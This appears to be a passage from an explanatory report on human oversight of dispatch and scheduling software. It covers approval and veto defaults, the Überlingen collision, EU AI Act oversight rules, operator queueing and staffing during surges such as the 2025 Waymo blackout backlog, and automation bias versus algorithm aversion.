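The experiment did not include approval mode. Two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues did, also with up to four simulated aircraft. According to Cummings and Mitchell, approval mode gave the best performance in the first study, but the second found no difference. Experiments have not shown that either mode is better in general, so the choice has to depend on how much harm each kind of error would do.

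### A rule for choosing the default

If there is no time for a human check, the software has to act automatically, and people should set its limits beforehand and review its actions afterward. If there is time, the choice depends on how easily someone can undo a wrong action:

- If undoing it is quick and cheap, the software should start at once or use veto mode.
- If it does lasting harm, the software should use approval mode, with a plan for what happens if nobody has answered by the last safe moment.

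A short calculation helps with that plan. Let p be the chance that the proposal is wrong, W the harm done by carrying out a wrong proposal, and L the harm done by holding back a right one. Acting without an answer does less harm on average if

p × W < (1 − p) × L, or p < L / (L + W)

W is smaller for more reversible actions. L usually grows as time runs out, so the best default can change during a single emergency. The numbers in the three cases below are invented.

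Suppose the scheduler proposes sending a crew and the operator does not respond. If the proposal is right, holding the crew back makes customers wait 20 minutes longer. If it is wrong, sending the crew makes other customers wait 10 minutes longer. Sending the crew therefore causes less delay on average as long as fewer than 20 / (20 + 10), or 67 percent, of proposals are wrong. Any scheduler worth using is wrong less often than that, so the crew should set out without an answer. It can still wait for permission before touching a line, because that step is far more dangerous than the drive.

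Suppose an overloaded line will fail in 20 minutes unless the utility disconnects a district of 10,000 customers for an hour. If the line fails, 200,000 customers lose power for three hours. A needless cut loses 10,000 customer-hours of service, while skipping a necessary one adds 590,000 to the loss (600,000 instead of 10,000). If the operator has not responded by the deadline, cutting power is better unless more than about 98 percent of such cuts would be needless. Even if harm to people who depend on medical equipment made a needless cut ten times as bad, the threshold would be about 86 percent.

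During the first few minutes, though, waiting does almost no harm, so L is close to zero and the software should wait. It could request approval from the operator at once and from a second operator after 5 minutes. After 15 minutes, it could announce that it will cut the power at minute 18 unless someone stops it, which switches it from approval mode to veto mode. If the software cannot estimate the deadline well, it needs to allow a larger margin.

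An ambulance is on its way to patient A when the scheduler proposes sending it to patient B, who seems to be in greater danger. If the recall is right but nobody approves it, B waits 2 minutes longer for the next ambulance. If the recall is wrong but goes ahead, A waits 12 minutes longer. If every minute of delay counts equally, an unanswered proposal should go ahead only if fewer than 2 / (2 + 12), or about 14 percent, of such proposals are wrong. If 20 percent are wrong, the ambulance should continue to A unless the operator approves the recall.

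But if B is in cardiac arrest, each minute may matter far more. Counting B's minutes three times raises the threshold to 6 / (6 + 12), or 33 percent, so the recall should go ahead. The ambulance service's doctors should set these weights in advance, because a dispatcher has no time to debate them. Meanwhile, the scheduler can send the next ambulance to B immediately, because that is easy to undo, and ask a dispatcher about the recall.

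For some actions, W is so large that the system must always treat the operator's silence as a refusal. One example is reconnecting a line while a crew may be working on it, no matter how long customers have been waiting.

### Überlingen: two orders in opposite directions

A default is not enough when a person does respond but contradicts an automatic instruction. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying toward the same point near Überlingen, Germany, at 36,000 feet. One air traffic controller in Zurich was working two stations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen, and the main telephone system was out of service.

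Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. The units on two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed, while the Tupolev kept descending. |
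| 29 | The controller told the Tupolev again to descend quickly. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller did not take it in. |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board died. |

The aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS, and the Tupolev would probably have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected. The controller's screen did not show the TCAS instructions, so he repeated his order for the Tupolev to descend without knowing that the Boeing was also descending.

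Germany's accident investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had acted against TCAS. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. A near miss over Japan in January 2001 had also involved conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS, but the international rules had not yet changed.

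In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller has told them to do something else, and must never maneuver against it. They may depart from it only if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

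The rule favors TCAS because the two units coordinate with each other and update faster than a controller's radar. It also lets each crew predict what the other will do without talking. The controller still has authority for the rest of the flight, when there is time to consider facts that TCAS lacks, such as other traffic and weather.

A power company faces a similar conflict if a crew's tablet shows one destination and a dispatcher gives another by radio. The dispatcher should usually take precedence here, because there is more time and the dispatcher may know about a closed road. The company has to decide this beforehand, and the dispatcher's order should cancel the tablet's. Otherwise the scheduler may send a second crew to the job the first has already accepted, and leave another job without a crew.

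People do not always follow a clear rule. Kuchar and Drumm, in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), reported that only 13 percent of pilots near Boston responded to TCAS instructions as promptly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. Another 63 percent moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24 percent moved in the opposite direction. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and relied on their own judgment, which is risky because they may have been looking at the wrong one.

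Those figures are almost two decades old and come from one area, so they do not show how often pilots comply now. Since then, a new version of TCAS has replaced a confusing instruction, "adjust vertical speed", with "level off". Some Airbus aircraft can also fly the maneuver on autopilot without waiting for the pilot to respond, though the pilot can still take over. A control room that expects people to carry out an automatic instruction within seconds should measure whether they do.

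### What the law requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets a general duty of oversight, whereas aviation has a rule for a specific conflict. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. They include the power to override and reverse outputs, and a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Leaving a veto screen unwatched would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

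None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for systems in critical infrastructure, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before then. As of December 2026, these dates are in force:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use, including critical infrastructure and emergency dispatch | From 2 December 2027 |
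| Safety components in regulated products, such as lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterward |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design has not changed |

The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) change which systems Article 14 covers, but not its wording. In critical infrastructure, the Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a "safety component". The new definition covers a component that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI used solely for efficiency, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

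The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and its user is an organization that a member state has formally identified as critical. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. The draft also suggests considering whether an independent backup could prevent the harm.

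The draft's examples help to classify a scheduler. Software that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic is high-risk, but software that only analyzes traffic flow is not. Tools for managing trouble tickets in digital infrastructure are not high-risk either. For electricity, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists software that detects anomalies in load distribution or shutdown procedures as high-risk, and demand forecasting for grid optimization as not high-risk.

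By these examples, a program that sends repair crews to damage tickets would probably fall outside the critical-infrastructure category, while one that decides when to cut power to a district could well fall inside it. The boundary is uncertain, partly because the draft, from May 2026, was written before the new definition, from July. A crew scheduler might count as endangering health if its failure left a hospital without power, even though its purpose is efficiency.

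Ambulance dispatch is a clearer case because the Act lists it separately, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, so the software does not have to be a safety component. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but the European Commission does not count a specific recommendation about a case as preparation.

In the U.S., NERC's standard on transmission operations requires the companies that run the high-voltage grid to act, or to order others to act, to keep their part of it reliable. Power plants and local utilities must comply unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. An operator who sees a line about to fail can therefore order a utility to disconnect customers without negotiating first.

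NERC's emergency standard also requires plans for manual load shedding that operators can carry out in time and that overlap as little as possible with automatic load shedding. If operators had already disconnected the customers that the automatic system relied on, it might have no load left to shed when the frequency fell. These rules authorize operators to act early but do not require their approval for automatic load shedding.

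### Whether a duty to permit override is a duty to wait

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not contain a general duty to wait for approval. Operators can use the override powers it requires in veto mode, where the system acts unless they object, and sometimes after the system has acted. The legislators explicitly required prior confirmation where they wanted it. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The Act also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on such a match in recorded footage, and the European Commission describes this restriction as an addition to the duties in Article 14. Both rules would be unnecessary if Article 14 required approval for every action.

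A reasonable counterargument is that oversight has to be effective, and the power to reverse an action is worthless when the harm is permanent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A five-second countdown before a dangerous switching action would create this illusion if operators usually need 20 seconds to understand the request.

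For irreversible actions, the law may in practice require something close to approval when there is time for it. When there is no time, people can still keep control by deciding in advance when the software may act and what it must never do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and change the system or the way an organization uses it. A utility that relies on systemic oversight for its fastest actions would need to show that its reviews lead to changes.

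The strongest legal case for a fast automatic action would include evidence that waiting does more harm than acting, for example from timed trials of how long operators take to respond. The Act does not say how many seconds a veto window must last. A utility that chose 30 seconds because it was the software's default would find that choice harder to defend than one whose storm exercise showed that 19 out of 20 operators could read the request, check it and press "stop" within that time.

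## How many requests one operator can handle

A 30-second veto window that works in an exercise, where requests arrive one at a time, can fail in an emergency where 40 arrive together. Companies usually base staffing on ordinary days, when requests have unrelated causes. For example, one driverless car might meet a badly parked van, and another might meet a closed lane an hour later. A few operators can help a large fleet because its cars rarely need them at the same moment. A power cut or a flood removes that advantage because it makes many units request help within minutes.

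### Arrival rate, capacity and utilization

Four quantities determine how long a request waits. The arrival rate is the number of new requests per minute. The service time is how long an operator spends on one request, including reading it. Capacity is the number of requests all the operators together can finish per minute. Utilization, the share of time operators are busy, equals the arrival rate divided by capacity, as long as the result is below 100 percent.

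In a hypothetical example, one operator supports 42 cars, each car sends a request every 30 minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds. The operator has 21 minutes of work in every 30, which is 70 percent utilization. Then a power cut makes each car send a request every 5 minutes. The operator now gets 21 minutes of work every 5 minutes, or 420 percent of what one person can do. A ratio of cars to operators is therefore of little use without an assumption about how often each car needs help.

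Waits grow long well before utilization reaches 100 percent. Requests arrive unevenly, and an operator cannot save an idle minute for the next busy one. If requests arrive at random and service times vary widely, a standard formula for one operator is

average wait = service time × utilization / (1 − utilization)

The table uses a 30-second service time. The figures for ten operators come from the Erlang C formula, which call centers use to plan staffing.

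| Utilization | Average wait, one operator | Average wait, ten operators sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Less than 1 second |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99% | 49.5 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

Raising utilization from 90 to 95 percent takes 6 percent more requests but more than doubles the wait. At the same utilization, requests wait much less with ten operators than with one, because a request waits only if all ten are busy. Above 100 percent, the formulas no longer apply because the queue keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts.

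### A 20-minute surge

Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 20 a minute. A power cut then produces 30 requests a minute for 20 minutes. In that time the operators clear 400 of the 600 requests, leaving 200. If they answer in order of arrival, the last request waits 200 / 20 = 10 minutes.

The disruption also continues after the surge ends. If ordinary requests keep arriving at 10 a minute, the operators reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute, so clearing it takes another 20 minutes.

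| Change | Requests left after 20 minutes | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Half of the requests no longer need an operator | Almost none | Seconds |
| Operators answer requests in groups of three, at 45 seconds per group | Almost none | Seconds |
| Five more operators join after 10 minutes | 100 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Ten more operators join after 10 minutes | Almost none | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

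Halving the requests cuts utilization from an impossible 150 percent to 75 percent. Grouping has the same effect here, but only because three related requests take less time together than separately. If a group of three took a full minute, the operators would have no spare time, and if it took longer, the backlog would return.

Extra operators help less than expected from their number, because a queue builds up before they arrive. Even with five more operators from the start, capacity would only match the arrival rate, and chance clusters of requests could still cause waits of around a minute.

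Answering the most urgent requests first changes who waits, though it does not shorten the queue. With ten operators working, one becomes free every 3 seconds on average, so a request at the front gets attention almost immediately. If the software can tell which cars are blocking a fire engine, those cars do not have to wait 10 minutes behind cars that are blocking nobody.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

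On December 20, 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service, told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, the software also requested confirmation from a remote assistance agent and the car waited for the answer, so these crossings were in effect in approval mode. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days after the outage, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in a spike and created a backlog.

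The timeline below comes from the company's filing, except for the mayor's text message, which the trade magazine Mass Transit (2026) reported.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Signals began to fail. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble crossing them. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rose far above the usual number, and answers slowed down. |
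| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars. |
| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out. |

The mayor kept sending locations of stuck cars for about three hours. Suspending rides reduces new requests but does not move a car already stopped in an intersection.

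#### Stops and staffing

California counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo first withheld its number of these events as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It later disclosed 1,593 stops in the affected area, about two per car. In more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. The SFCTA summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to be a count of stops.

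Waymo's total of 1,593 stops includes cars held up by traffic and by other drivers, and the company has not said how many were waiting for confirmation. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. Most crossings went smoothly, but the others helped block streets.

The number of agents on duty that night is not public either. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number for the following February at about 70 worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. According to a letter from Waymo to Senator Edward Markey, which his office published with one from the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026), about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. They answer requests from a shared pool, but the software matches each request only with agents certified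 for it, so fewer than 70 may be able to answer a given question.

Waymo also told the senator that it plans staffing from request rates by city and time of day and from projected mileage. Such a forecast can predict a busy Saturday evening but not a substation fire. If 829 cars each sent a request at once, and each request took an assumed 30 seconds, 70 agents with nothing else to do would need about six minutes to answer them. That single round of requests would keep hundreds of cars standing for more than two minutes.

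#### The effect on emergency services

Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency department, told a city hearing on March 2, 2026 that city dispatchers trying to report stuck cars had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Carroll added that the mayor reached the company's executives almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the hearing, contrasted the wait with the 30 seconds the law allows.

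SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. In its filing, Waymo said it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, but declined to speculate about first responders' wider experience.

A backlog of requests can create new ones. A dispatcher who gets no answer calls again, and a car waiting in an intersection blocks other cars, which may then need help too. Smith, a legal scholar, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that night. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Clearing a jam of robotaxis may require freeing one particular car first, which is hard if the software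 treats each car as a separate case.

Smith wrote before Waymo explained the stops and also considered two other causes, lost wireless contact and software that rejected the agents' advice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also affected cellular networks, so lost contact was plausible. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the timing better, because the cars had coped for hours before requests surged at about 5 p.m. Lost connections may still have added to the delay.

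Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after the surge began. At the hearing, its representatives said they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. In the invented example, 55 minutes at the same rates would leave 550 unanswered requests and a wait of more than 27 minutes for the last one. A company that expects the cause of a surge to end soon can therefore build up a large backlog while it waits.

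#### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and the cars there can cross dark signals without asking. In such an outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance," according to a company manager quoted in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing operational problems. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

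Waymo adopted the confirmation rule during its early deployment, when it wanted to be especially cautious, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. Waymo kept the rule unchanged even though the number of requests grew with the fleet and the size of the outage. Any company that requires approval for a routine action should repeat its staffing calculation whenever it adds vehicles or crews.

Dropping the confirmation also removes a safety check, whose value is unknown because Waymo has not published how often agents told a car not to cross. If they almost never did, the requests caused delay with little benefit. Remote staff also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. According to the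 same report, all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot calculate the staff's utilization.

Waymo's San Francisco fleet also came under stress in later episodes that did not involve a widespread power cut. On July 4, 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of charge and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). On November 18, several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo had tracked that storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

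Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that the company stopped all service in the city at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storms. This is an effective way to prevent a surge because parked cars send few requests. A taxi company can do this because its passengers have other ways to travel. An ambulance service or a power company has to keep its crews working during the storm, so it needs to reduce the number of requests from each crew.

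### Two operators and 24 robots

Operators can share one queue, as Waymo's agents do, or each take responsibility for part of the fleet. In theory, sharing is faster. If two operators are each busy 80 percent of the time and take 30 seconds per request, the average wait is 2 minutes with separate queues and about 53 seconds with a shared one, because no request waits for one operator while the other is idle.

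Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested both arrangements with 24 pairs of people. Each pair supervised 24 simulated robots that explored a disaster area by themselves. The operators watched the robots' video for victims and marked them on a map, and they could steer a robot by hand for a better view. In half of the pairs, both people could control any robot, while in the other half, each person controlled 12.

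Every pair completed three 25-minute sessions. In one, the software gave no advice about when to switch robots. In another, it beeped and suggested switching after an operator had spent 30 seconds on one robot. In the third, it gave the same signal, then switched the operator to another robot 5 seconds later.

Sharing the robots did not significantly change how many victims pairs found or missed, but it reduced the workload they reported, especially for the busier member of each pair. Pairs who shared talked for about 3 minutes per session, compared with less than 1 minute for pairs who didn't. Among pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors, possibly because they caught each other's mistakes.

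Gao and colleagues then built a computer model of the experiment to see when sharing robots would matter. Sharing spread the work much better when most victims appeared in one half of the fleet, but helped little when they appeared evenly across both halves. It also helped when one operator was slow. When that operator's service time reached six times the original, their busy time was about three times their partner's with divided robots, but only about 1.5 times with shared ones. The advantage shrank when one operator put in less effort and left the work to the other.

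A storm often hits one district much harder than the next, which favors a shared queue. If software assigns each request to the next free operator, operators also need much less discussion about who takes what. The experiment tested only pairs, most of whom were strangers to each other, so it does not show whether this works for a large control room.

The advice on when to move on did not change the number of victims found, but it affected how quickly people with their own 12 robots marked a victim who had come into view. They took 103 seconds on average without advice, 88 seconds with a suggestion and 129 seconds with forced switching. When the pairs shared all the robots, the advice made no significant difference to this time.

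Forced switching probably slowed operators because it interrupted them in the middle of a task and left them to work out what the next robot was doing. The software also chose that robot at random, so the result is weak evidence about systems that move operators to the most urgent request. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) calculated where attention would be most useful. They concluded that such a calculation should guide operators but not bind them, because small changes in the situation can make its predictions wrong. A control room could put the most urgent request at the top of the screen and still let the operator finish a nearly complete task first.

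### The 70 percent threshold

Crandall and colleagues also measured how many robots one person could manage. In an 8-minute simulated mission, 16 people used two, four, six or eight robots to collect objects from a building, and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, operators could have left two unused and done about as well as with six, but only three did so. Most sent in more robots than they could handle and tried to get them out in the last minute. An overloaded operator may not cut back without help, so the software or a supervisor should limit the number of active units.

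The limit of four to six applies to that task, in which robots needed help often, but the 42 cars in the invented example needed it so rarely that one person could manage them all. Utilization makes such different jobs comparable, and a common rule of thumb in research on supervising several vehicles is to keep it below about 70 percent. The remaining time lets operators look around, handle an unusually long request and catch up after a busy spell.

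As a quick check on a staffing plan, the rule is useful. In the earlier formula,

units per operator = 0.7 × time between one unit's requests / service time

If each crew needs a 2-minute decision every 40 minutes, one operator can handle 0.7 × 40 / 2 = 14 crews. If a storm makes each crew need a decision every 10 minutes, the number falls to 3.5.

People don't suddenly fail at 70 percent utilization, though, and the wait at that level depends on how many operators share the work. As the earlier table shows, requests wait 70 seconds on average for a single operator but 2 seconds for a team of ten. A control room with short deadlines and one operator on duty needs a limit well below 70 percent.

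Average utilization can also hide a surge. Suppose ten operators face 50 percent utilization for 50 minutes and then 170 percent for 10 minutes. The hourly average is 70 percent, yet 140 requests are waiting at the end of the hour, and the last one waits 7 minutes. Planners should calculate the load over periods no longer than the delay they can tolerate.

Measured busy time also leaves out some of the work. In the model by Gao and colleagues, operators did not count as busy while they looked through the robots' video without handling a particular victim, although this was an important part of the job. Operators with low utilization may still respond slowly because they fail to notice a request, as often happened in the MIT experiment with four aircraft.

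A safer method is to start from the longest acceptable wait. If operators must answer each request within 60 seconds, the company can simulate its worst plausible surge and check what share of requests they answer in that time. It can then add staff or send operators fewer requests until that share is high enough, regardless of the resulting utilization.

### Which requests to drop, group or settle automatically

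Operators have little time during a surge to decide which requests can be handled without them, so the company should set the rules beforehand, as in this table for a power company.

| Request | Treatment in a surge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may be in immediate danger, or a unit is blocking an emergency service | Answer first | A utility truck blocks an ambulance |
| The action could do lasting harm | Keep waiting for a person | Reconnecting a line that a crew may be touching |
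| Many requests have the same cause and the same answer | Group them | Twelve crews need a new route because one bridge has closed |
| The software is usually right, and a mistake is cheap to undo | Settle automatically | Sending a crew toward its next routine job |
| The request is out of date, a duplicate or a small improvement | Drop it | A new list would save 3 minutes of driving |

Some requests stop needing an answer while they wait in the queue. Waymo told Senator Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The software should remove these requests from the queue at once so that operators don't spend time on them.

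Suppose that under these rules, 6 of the 30 requests a minute in the earlier surge can be dropped, 6 can go through automatically, and 12 form three groups of four. Operators then handle three groups at 45 seconds each and 6 single requests at 30 seconds each. That is 315 seconds of work a minute for a team with 600 seconds available, so utilization falls from 150 percent to about 53 percent without extra staff.

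Every dropped or delayed request also needs a safe default. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. A repair crew can finish its current job or wait at a depot. Stopping is a poor default when the unit blocks others, as the cars in San Francisco did. Smith argues that pausing in an active traffic lane should not count as a safe state.

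The surge rules should start when requests arrive faster than operators can clear them, because an alarm based on long waits comes later. In the invented example, the arrival rate exceeds capacity from the first minute, but the wait does not reach 5 minutes until 10 minutes into the surge. Waymo's new alert likewise responds to a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

Emergency services should not have to join the general queue. A separate line helps only if operators are free to answer it, and an operator reserved for that line cannot take other requests. If two of the ten operators in the example were reserved for it, the backlog after 20 minutes would be 280 requests instead of 200, and the last ordinary request would wait 17.5 minutes instead of 10. Sending urgent calls to the next free operator avoids most of this added delay, if every operator is trained to handle them.

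Answering requests automatically adds a risk, because one wrong rule can affect every unit at the same time. If the software wrongly treats a flooded underpass as passable, it could send a dozen crews there before anyone checks. Operators should therefore keep checking a sample of the automatic decisions. In the example, checking one in 20 would take less than 10 seconds of the team's combined time each minute, and any operator who found a serious mistake could suspend the rule. The normal rules should return only after the backlog has cleared, since the power may come back on while 200 requests are still waiting.

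## How to keep operators from accepting bad schedules or rejecting good ones

Operators can misjudge a request even when they have enough time for every one. They may approve a list that sends a crew down a flooded road, which is automation bias, or rework a good list because one assignment looks odd, which is algorithm aversion. The two problems need opposite corrections, so a control room has to find out which one it has before trying to fix it. It may have both, in different operators or in the same operator at different hours of a storm.

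### How each error develops under time pressure

Automation bias usually grows out of good experience:

1. The scheduler proposes a list. Approving it takes one click, but checking it means opening the map and the damage reports and thinking of an alternative.
2. The operator checks the first dozen lists carefully and finds nothing wrong.
3. More lists arrive as the storm gets worse, so the operator spends less time on each. Nothing bad happens, because most of the lists are right.
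4. The operator ends up looking only at the proposal, which shows the facts that the scheduler used. The fact that would expose a mistake, such as a driver's radio report of a flooded road, is somewhere else.
5. A wrong list arrives, looks like all the others, and goes out to the crews.

Even diligent operators can accept bad schedules when they are busy. One participant in Clare's 2013 experiment with the MIT simulator wrote, "If there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust" the scheduler.

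Algorithm aversion often starts with a surprise:

1. The scheduler sends a crew past a nearby job to a distant one. There may be a good reason, but the screen doesn't show it.
2. The operator has no time to work out the reason and swaps the two jobs.
3. The crew finishes both jobs, so the change seems to have worked. Nobody sees how the original list would have turned out.
4. The operator changes the next odd-looking list more readily.

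Operators lose trust in scheduling software faster when it makes a real mistake, especially early on. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites experiments in which an algorithm's early errors made people rely on it too little in later decisions.

Scheduling software often surprises operators even when it works as intended. Of the 48 people in Clare's experiment, 42 percent said their trust in the scheduler fell during the missions, and 17 percent said it rose. About a third wanted to assign vehicles by hand because they disagreed with an assignment. Some of these assignments may have been poor, but others may have been based on a vehicle's fuel or speed, which the participant had not considered.

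### What the two errors look like in the records

A control room can look for both errors in its logs, although each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern in the records | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves nearly every list within seconds | Automation bias | The lists are short, familiar and right |
| Approval takes as long for a simple list as for a complicated one | Automation bias | The operator already knew the facts from the radio |
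| The operator edits many lists, but the crews do no better than the original lists would have | Algorithm aversion | The operator is pursuing a goal that the objective function leaves out |
| The next operator often reverses the edits | Algorithm aversion | Conditions changed between shifts |

If the company has audited a sample of lists and knows roughly how many are wrong, it can partly judge an operator's changes by counting them. Suppose that 10 in 100 lists are wrong. An operator who changes only 1 in 100 is catching at most a tenth of the errors. An operator who changes 30 in 100 must be changing at least 20 that were right, and those changes take time even when they do no harm.

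Observing how operators use the scheduler is more informative than asking how much they trust it. In a control-room experiment described below, one student ignored the software's advice and failed the task, yet reported more trust in the software than a student who had followed the advice.

### Why a remedy for one can worsen the other

A manager who discovers automation bias may warn operators that the scheduler makes mistakes. The warning makes them more suspicious of good schedules as well as bad ones.

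Suppose that, after the warning, the operator in the earlier invented example corrects 80 percent of wrong proposals instead of 60, but spoils 15 percent of right ones instead of 5. The other values stay the same.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Net minutes gained per proposal before the warning | Net minutes gained per proposal after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.575 | −1.225 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.05 |
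| 20% | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The warning helps only if more than about 14 percent of the scheduler's lists are wrong. Below that, it slows the response, even though the operator catches a third more errors. Praising the scheduler has the opposite effect. Operators wrongly change fewer correct lists but accept more incorrect ones. The most useful remedies therefore help operators tell correct lists from incorrect ones, rather than raising or lowering their trust in the scheduler.

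#### Lowering trust on purpose

Clare's experiment tested the effect of changing only operators' trust in the scheduler. Before flying two 20-minute missions, a third of the participants read six favorable comments by earlier users of the scheduler, a third read six complaints, and a third read nothing. The scheduler was known to search short-sightedly, so Clare expected people who trusted it less to step in more often and do better. A computer model predicted that participants who read the complaints would search 9 percent more area than those who read nothing.

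Across all 48 participants, the comments made no significant difference to the area searched. Reading praise raised trust by about 14 percent compared with reading no comments, but reading complaints did not significantly lower it. By the end of the experiment, trust no longer differed significantly among the three groups.

The comments did seem to matter for the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week. They started with more trust in the scheduler than the other participants. Gamers who had read the complaints searched about 10 percent more ground than those who had read the praise. They also asked for new plans more often, spent less time studying each one and added more search tasks.

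This result is promising but weak. It comes from comparing five people with six, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. Clare also decided to look at gamers separately after seeing some of the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. The benefit also depends on the scheduler's known weakness, and lowering trust in a scheduler that rarely makes mistakes would probably do harm.

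The complaints may also have led to serious errors. In 14 of the 96 missions, someone destroyed a target by mistake or against orders, and 11 of those missions were flown by people who had read the complaints. That group also took 61 percent longer than the praise group to answer one message and 46 percent longer to answer another. Clare thinks they most likely had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood their orders. A storm operator who distrusts every assignment might likewise miss a message that a crew is still working on a line.

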